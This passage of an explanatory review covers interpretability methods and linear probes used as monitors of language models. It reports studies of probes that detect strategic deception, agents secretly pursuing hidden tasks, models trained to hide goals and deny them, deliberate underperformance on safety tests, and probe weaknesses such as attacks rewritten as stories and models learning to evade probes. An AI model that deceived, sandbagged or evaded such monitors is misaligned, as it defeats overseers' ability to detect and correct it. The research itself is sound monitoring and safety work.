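The distinction matters just as much to a researcher who wants to change s in an artificial network. Adding (1, 0) to the two values raises s by 1 and leaves n alone. Adding (0.5, −0.5), which follows the decoder's weights, also raises the decoder's output by 1, but the resulting activity is what the network would have produced if s had risen by 1 and n had fallen by 0.5. If a later layer reads only x₁, this edit has half the intended effect. If another part of the network uses n, the edit disturbs that part too.

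### Probe weights and differences of averages

Many researchers steer language models with the difference between the average activations for two kinds of input, rather than with a probe's weights. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, for example, do this with true and false statements. Haufe and colleagues' formula connects the two approaches. They show that for a decoder fitted by least squares, the pattern is proportional to the covariance of each channel with the label. With two labels, that covariance points along the difference between the two averages.

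In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) measured how far apart the two kinds of direction are in language models. Across 150 probes, the median cosine between the pattern and the difference of averages was 0.99, where 1 means two directions are identical. The median cosine between the probe's weights and the pattern was only 0.30 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.23 in Qwen-2.5-7B, or angles of about 73° and 77°. The weights also varied more when the researchers trained the same probe on different questions.

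These angles do not show which direction is better for steering. Steering with probe weights worked almost perfectly in Othello-GPT, but Tiwari and colleagues found that the weights of a truth probe poorly predicted which features would change a model's answers.

A difference of averages can mislead because it includes everything that correlates with the label. In case B of the toy system, where the output depends only on s, the average activity is (0.8, 1) when z is 1 and (−0.8, −1) when z is −1. Adding the difference, (1.6, 2), to the activity raises the output by 1.6, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the system uses z. Adding the probe's weights, (0, 1), leaves the output unchanged. A change in behaviour after steering is therefore weak evidence of use unless the researcher has ruled out correlated features.

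Mehrafarin and Konstas's steering experiment shows that a difference can be readable in activations across many inputs without being useful to add to them. They had language models answer questions by reasoning in writing, and saved the activations at each word. They then patched these activations, one at a time, into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. On average over 25 tasks, 17% of the patches made Llama-3.1-8B answer correctly, and 28% made Qwen-2.5-7B do so. Linear probes could predict which activations would work, even for new questions. Given one activation that worked and one that didn't, the probes for Llama-3.1-8B ranked the working one higher 84% of the time.

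For each question, the researchers averaged the successful and unsuccessful activations separately, then combined the two averages into a single direction. Before the model answered, they rotated its last activation vector to point in that direction.

| Condition | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 46% | 52% |
| Written reasoning | 69% | 77% |
| Immediate prompt, rotated to the question's own direction | 85% | 86% |
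| Immediate prompt, rotated to the task's average direction | 46% | 50% |

The researchers identified successful activations by checking the model's answers against the correct ones, so the question-specific directions behind the high scores in the third row may largely carry the answers to their own questions. The average direction for a task could not carry individual answers, and it brought no improvement. But a full rotation also discards the original vector's direction, so this test may understate what a shared direction could do if researchers added it more gently.

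### A patch that works through a silent unit

Makelov and colleagues showed that swapping activity along a direction can mislead even when the output changes exactly as predicted. Their example is a network that copies its input x. Its three units have the values h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. Unit 1 varies with the input but isn't connected to the output, and unit 2 is strongly connected to the output but is always zero, so x reaches the output only through unit 3.

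Suppose a researcher runs the network with an input of 1 and patches in activity from a run with an input of 5.

| What the researcher patches | Units after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching the direction (1, 1, 0) changes the output as completely as patching unit 3 does. Along this direction, the two runs differ only because of unit 1, whose value is 4 higher in the second run. The patch splits that difference equally, adding 2 to unit 1 and 2 to unit 2. The change to unit 1 has no effect, but the change to unit 2 raises the output by 4. (If the weight on unit 2 were 1, the output would move only halfway, to 3.) The patch therefore works through unit 2, a route that no input activates, but a researcher who saw only the output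 might conclude that the network stores x along (1, 1, 0).

Makelov and colleagues argue that this is likely to happen in language models. The MLP layers in these models compute many activations and then multiply them by a matrix with fewer outputs than inputs, so many directions of activity have no effect on the rest of the model. A search such as DAS can combine one of these disconnected directions with a dormant one.

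They tested this in GPT-2 with unfinished sentences that name two people. In one, Mary and John go to a store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone, whom the model should identify as Mary. They used DAS to find a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the order of the names, although earlier research had found that this layer contributes very little to the task. A crucial part of the direction was disconnected from the output. They also found a direction for the same information in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, and confirmed its role with further experiments.

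The same mechanism may explain other researchers' earlier finding that a small change to a layer's weights can alter a fact that a model states, even if the layer does not appear to store that fact. Makelov and colleagues show that a patch along one direction is approximately equivalent to such a change, so the change could also work through a dormant route.

### Wu and colleagues' reply

Wu and colleagues, several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" and argue that these directions reflect real facts about how the network responds. They point out that x can be written as x − x + x, so there can be several valid descriptions of how a network copies its input. Makelov and colleagues had considered a similar interpretation, in which a layer contains two representations of the same variable and their effects normally cancel. They thought it implausible that almost every MLP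 layer between two communicating parts of a model would contain such a pair.

Wu and colleagues also criticize the test that Makelov and colleagues used to identify illusions. The test divides a direction into a part that doesn't affect the output and a part that does. If patching the second part alone has much less effect than patching the whole direction, the direction counts as illusory. Wu and colleagues apply the test to unit 3 of the toy network, which everyone agrees is the genuine route. The part of (0, 0, 1) that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that vector raises the output only to 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would wrongly classify unit 3 as illusory.

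This counterexample depends on using the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2), which is shorter than the length of one that the patching formula requires. Wu and colleagues note that the original test rescales the vector and write that this would make the discrepancy larger. In fact, rescaling removes the discrepancy, because the units become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5. The misleading direction (1, 1, 0) would also pass the rescaled test, because the part of it that affects the output points the same way as (0, 0.4, 0.2). The toy network has only one output and is too simple to show whether the test works in a language model.

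Their more general geometric point does not depend on that calculation. A network's activity can vary along directions that later layers ignore, and a genuine representation may partly overlap with them. A direction therefore cannot be dismissed just because later layers ignore part of it, or because patching along it creates activity that no input would produce. In the toy network, patching unit 3 gives (1, 0, 5), which is as impossible in normal operation as (3, 2, 1).

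Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. For the directions in MLP layers, interchange intervention accuracy was between 0% and 4.2%, although GPT-2 does the task correctly 91.6% of the time. They interpret this as a failure to find anything. In their own work with the language model Alpaca, DAS reached about 85% even in demanding tests. Makelov and colleagues had instead measured how far a patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name over the other one. A patch can reduce that preference considerably without reversing the answer, so the same direction can score high on this measure and low on interchange intervention accuracy.

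On the question of whether information is used, the toy network supports Makelov and colleagues' main concern. Unit 2 can affect the output, but it has the same value for every input, so it carries no information about x. The patch shows what the network would do if unit 2 carried x, but in normal operation the output depends on x only through unit 3. In a language model, researchers do not know in advance which path the information takes, so they need evidence from unpatched runs that the activity varies with the variable and that this variation affects the output.

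## Probes used as monitors of language models

Like a brain–machine interface, a probe that monitors a language model for deception or harmful requests only has to predict well. Someone who only wants a warning does not need to know how information moves through the network. The difference between decodable and used information matters when a developer wants to explain or change the model's behaviour.

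A probe can detect a behaviour accurately without providing a way to control it. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked the small model Gemma 2-2B about real things and invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From the fifth layer onwards, a linear probe separated the two kinds of question perfectly. But adding the difference between the two groups' average activations made the model refuse less often and invent more answers. For another behaviour, the choice between two output formats, a single direction could be used both to detect the choice and to reverse it. A developer cannot tell from a probe's accuracy whether the signal it detects can also be used for control. Tiwari and colleagues likewise found that the features a truth probe weighted most heavily were mostly not the ones that drove the model's answers.

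### Monitors for deception

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* in 2025, and several later studies reuse their methods or data. According to Bajwa and Poesio's *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), the Apollo researchers trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B by telling the model to be honest in one prompt and deceptive in another, then inserting the same unfinished statement as its reply. Because the statement was identical in both cases, a difference in the activations should reflect whether the model intended to finish it truthfully. The difference could also reflect the instruction itself, the same ambiguity that affected Long and colleagues' probes.

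The Apollo researchers then tested the probes on very different conversations, in which a model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety tests. Logistic regression was the best of their methods at distinguishing deceptive replies from unrelated conversations, but the methods differed less at distinguishing deceptive replies from honest ones.

Researchers often evaluate monitors by AUROC, the same measure as choice probability. Here it is the chance that a deceptive example scores higher than an honest one. A monitor in use also needs a threshold for raising the alarm, and a high AUROC does not guarantee that a good threshold exists. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a linear probe for detecting falsification by AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. The probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive transcripts when the threshold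 was set to wrongly flag 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it was set to wrongly flag 1%.

The agents in that test ran on Google's Gemini, but the probe read the activations of another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed Gemini's transcripts. The probe therefore detected Gemini's deception from activity in GLM that could not have caused it.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on a much larger dataset of 163,016 conversations, in which either the conversation or common knowledge shows whether the model's last answer is false. They tested the probes on agents doing an ordinary task, some of which also had instructions to do a second task secretly. After each step, they inserted a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for. The monitor's output was the difference between the probe's scores for the answers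 "Yes" and "No".

In one set of 14 scenarios, the strongest probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that judged the agent's actions from the text. The difference was larger at a false-positive rate of 1%. For agents running on Qwen3.5-397B, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps in the secret task than a text monitor running on Kimi K3. Performance was still improving when the researchers ran out of training data.

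These results may be too favorable for two reasons. The researchers set each threshold on the same steps they used for scoring, so the false-positive rate could be higher on new data. The text monitors also could not see the agent's system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation), even though it can affect the activations that a probe reads.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested the probe on lies that no text monitor could identify. They used eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. The same denial could be a lie from one version and honest from another. The probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five versions and 0.63 for the worst. The probe was not clearly better than asking the model whether its denial was truthful and comparing the probabilities it gave to the two possible answers. That method had a median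 AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe.

One version recommended a fictional company to business customers but behaved normally with users of a free service. At a false-positive rate of 2%, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials to business customers, but flagged only 2% of its denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model does not believe it has the goal when talking to free users. This is plausible, because training kept its behaviour with them close to the original model's. But a lie that the probe missed would produce the same low score, so the probe cannot confirm this explanation.

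### A deployed monitor for harmful requests

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed the probes that the company now uses in Gemini. The table compares a simple linear probe, the probe the researchers selected for further study, and Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a text monitor.

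| Error | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
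| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Jailbreaks are changes to a prompt that help it get past a model's safeguards.

The linear probe failed on long prompts because it averages its score over every token, the words or word fragments the model reads. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. If 50 tokens of a harmful request score 10 each and 899,950 tokens of ordinary code score −1 each, the average is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 for the code alone. The selected probe instead averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result, which would be 10 in this example.

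Taking the maximum score creates the opposite risk, false alarms, because harmless text in a long prompt has hundreds of thousands of chances to score highly. One probe that used the highest-scoring single tokens caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

Even a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, the selected probe, at its short-prompt error rates, would raise about 91 correct alarms and 7,000 false ones per million requests. Kramár and colleagues therefore used the probe alone for clear cases and sent uncertain ones to a language model. When the language model handled about 8% of requests, the combination made fewer errors than either monitor alone, though the margins of error were wide. Running the probe alone costs less than one ten-thousandth as much as running the language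 model.

Attackers can also adapt, as the high miss rate for stories suggests. Training a model against a probe may make the probe less informative, since the model can learn to change the activations the probe reads instead of its behavior.

### What the harmfulness probes had learned

Even a monitor that only needs to predict can fail if it has learned a pattern that does not hold in new data. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven language models to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The harmless examples came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and the harmful ones from one of two other datasets.

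| Test data | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Held-out requests from the training datasets | 98.8–100% |
| Dolly (new, all harmless) | 79.2–95.2% |
| HarmBench (new, all harmful) | 0–30.5% |
| AdvBench (new, all harmful) | 0.4–43.4% |

On whatever feature these probes had learned, the new harmful requests evidently looked more like the harmless training examples than the harmful ones.

Wang and colleagues tested how much of the original task required an understanding of harm by training a naive Bayes classifier on counts of words and short phrases, without the language model's activations. Its accuracy on familiar data was between 84% and 100%, and usually above 95%. The datasets therefore differ so much in vocabulary and phrasing that a score of 98% is weak evidence that a probe has learned anything about harm. This comparison does not show that the probes relied on the same words. Wang and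 colleagues also scored the classifier only on familiar data, so they could not say whether it would have failed on the same new requests.

In a more direct test, the researchers asked a language model to replace the harmful words in each request but keep its structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes still labelled 63% to 92% of these harmless versions harmful. When the researchers paraphrased the harmless versions to change their structure as well, the probes labelled 83% to 100% of them harmless. The probes had apparently learned how harmful requests in the training data were phrased. Some words mattered too, because the probes also flagged 40% to 80% of safe questions with alarming vocabulary, such as one about killing a Python process (stopping a program).

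The language models themselves could recognise harmful requests. When Wang and colleagues asked three of them to classify the requests, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time, including on HarmBench and AdvBench. The probes' training data had allowed the probes to learn an easier distinction than harmfulness. Lampinen and colleagues found that classifiers trained on much simpler networks also tended to learn the easier features.

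These results may not apply to every harmfulness probe. Wang and colleagues trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless dataset, and mainly used last-token activations. Kramár and colleagues included harmless security questions in their training data, so a probe could not succeed just by recognising the topic.

### Probes that read the format

Developers worry that a model may behave better when it recognises a test, and some researchers have used probes as evidence that models recognise tests. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) points out that test questions usually have a distinctive format, such as multiple choice, while real users write freely. Devbunova used a language model to rewrite users' requests as benchmark questions, and used opening lines from a dialogue test as informal test prompts. The table gives the percentage of prompts that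 two linear probes of Llama-3.1-8B labelled as tests.

| Prompts | Trained on the first two groups | Trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Users' requests | 0% | 0% |
| Users' requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Informal test prompts | 0% | 100% |

The first probe had learned to recognise the format. The second did much better, but the prompts in the table came from the same four sources it was trained on, so it may have learned to recognise each source rather than a prompt's purpose. Devbunova also tried both probes on AdvBench and HarmBench, which researchers use to test models' safety, and neither probe labelled any of their prompts as tests.

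Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, studied a similar confusion in Qwen3-14B. They took examples of three kinds of reasoning, each from a different dataset, and a linear probe identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy. When they subtracted everything in the activations that they could predict from the dataset, the number of answer options and the response length, the probe's accuracy fell to chance. They concluded that it had detected only format.

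The drop to chance does not support that conclusion. Subtracting the part of each activation that can be predicted from the dataset gives all three datasets the same average activation, and by the theorem behind LEACE, no linear probe can then beat a constant guess. The probe would therefore have dropped to chance even if it had detected a real difference in reasoning. The study does show that the two explanations cannot be separated using its labels, because all examples of each kind of reasoning came from a single dataset.

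### Does a monitor need a feature that the model uses?

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, argue that only features a model uses can reliably indicate how it will behave. In case B of the toy system, for example, the output is s, and z agrees with s on 90% of inputs, so a monitor that predicts the output from z is right 90% of the time. If z later agrees with s on only half the inputs, that monitor's accuracy falls to 50%, but a monitor that reads s is still always right. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues more broadly that researchers need to state their claims in causal terms to know when a conclusion will transfer.

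This reasoning applies to monitors that predict what the model will do. A monitor for harmful requests instead predicts a fact about the request. A probe could read information about harm reliably even in a model that complied with everything and might make no use of that information. The opposing view is that only performance on suitable test data matters, and developers often choose monitors that way. Kramár and colleagues, for example, picked their probe by its error rates, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

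Huang and colleagues compared the two kinds of probe directly, though for predicting correct answers rather than detecting deception. They used tasks for which earlier research had proposed at least part of the algorithm a language model follows. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to locate activity in Llama-3-8B that carries the algorithm's intermediate values. They trained one probe to predict from this activity whether the model's answer would be right, and another to predict it from activity at the last token of the prompt, a common default. They then changed details of the questions that should not affect the answer. The table gives the AUROC for two of the five tasks.

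| Task | Questions | Probe on used activity | Probe on last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? | Familiar | 0.955 | 0.955 |
| | Different currency format | 0.693 | 0.627 |
| | Typing errors | 0.862 | 0.840 |
| Recall a fact | Familiar | 0.895 | 0.895 |
| | Different language | 0.910 | 0.808 |
| | Different worked examples | 0.917 | 0.858 |

Neither probe was clearly better on familiar questions, but the probe on used activity did better after every change to the questions. It also did better on both tests in a third task, and the two probes were nearly equal in the other two. Someone who cares only about performance could object that testing on changed questions would have identified the better probe without any causal analysis. The causal analysis is most useful when nobody can predict how the inputs will change.

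Probes on causal features did not always perform best. In one test with reworded sentences, a probe on the causal feature scored 0.665, while a probe on activity outside that feature scored 0.749. Some features in early layers had strong effects on the output but predicted errors poorly, perhaps because the model computes them whether or not it answers correctly. The method also requires a proposed algorithm, and researchers have none that covers deception in general.

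A probe can even predict better than its rivals while reading activity with almost no causal effect. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain how this happens in linear regression. If the researcher first rotates the activations so that their coordinates are uncorrelated, the probe's weight on each coordinate is

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

Here cov is the coordinate's covariance with the target, σ² is its variance, n is the number of examples, and λ is a penalty on large weights. Suppose one coordinate has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 2, and another has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.5 and 10, so the coordinate that barely varies gets a much larger weight. If λ/n is 0.1, the weights become 0.49 and 0.01.

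In a small network that predicts sequences of symbols, the probe without a penalty had about a tenth of the penalised probe's error on held-out data. But changing the network's activity along the unpenalised probe's directions had almost no effect on its output, while changing it along the penalised probe's directions altered the output largely as intended. In Llama-2-7B, with probes for people's birth years, the penalised probe had the lower held-out error and also gave better control of the output. The held-out data in both experiments resembled the training data, so the study does not show which probe would work better on a new kind of input.

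Bajwa and Poesio come closest to a comparison for deception itself. They used the same directions in Llama-3.1-8B to detect behaviour and to steer it, and based their conclusions about detection on data unlike the training data. In all three cases, the direction that steered behaviour most strongly was not the best detector. Logistic regression detected best and the difference of averages steered best for deception and for recognising high-stakes situations, while the reverse was true for sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's false belief.

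This counts against choosing a monitor by how well its direction steers the model, but a direction can steer well even if the model doesn't normally use it. A direct test would take two deception probes that perform equally well on conversations like those in their training data, and compare them on kinds of deception absent from that data. One probe would read activity that the model has been shown to use, and the other would read activity that it does not use.
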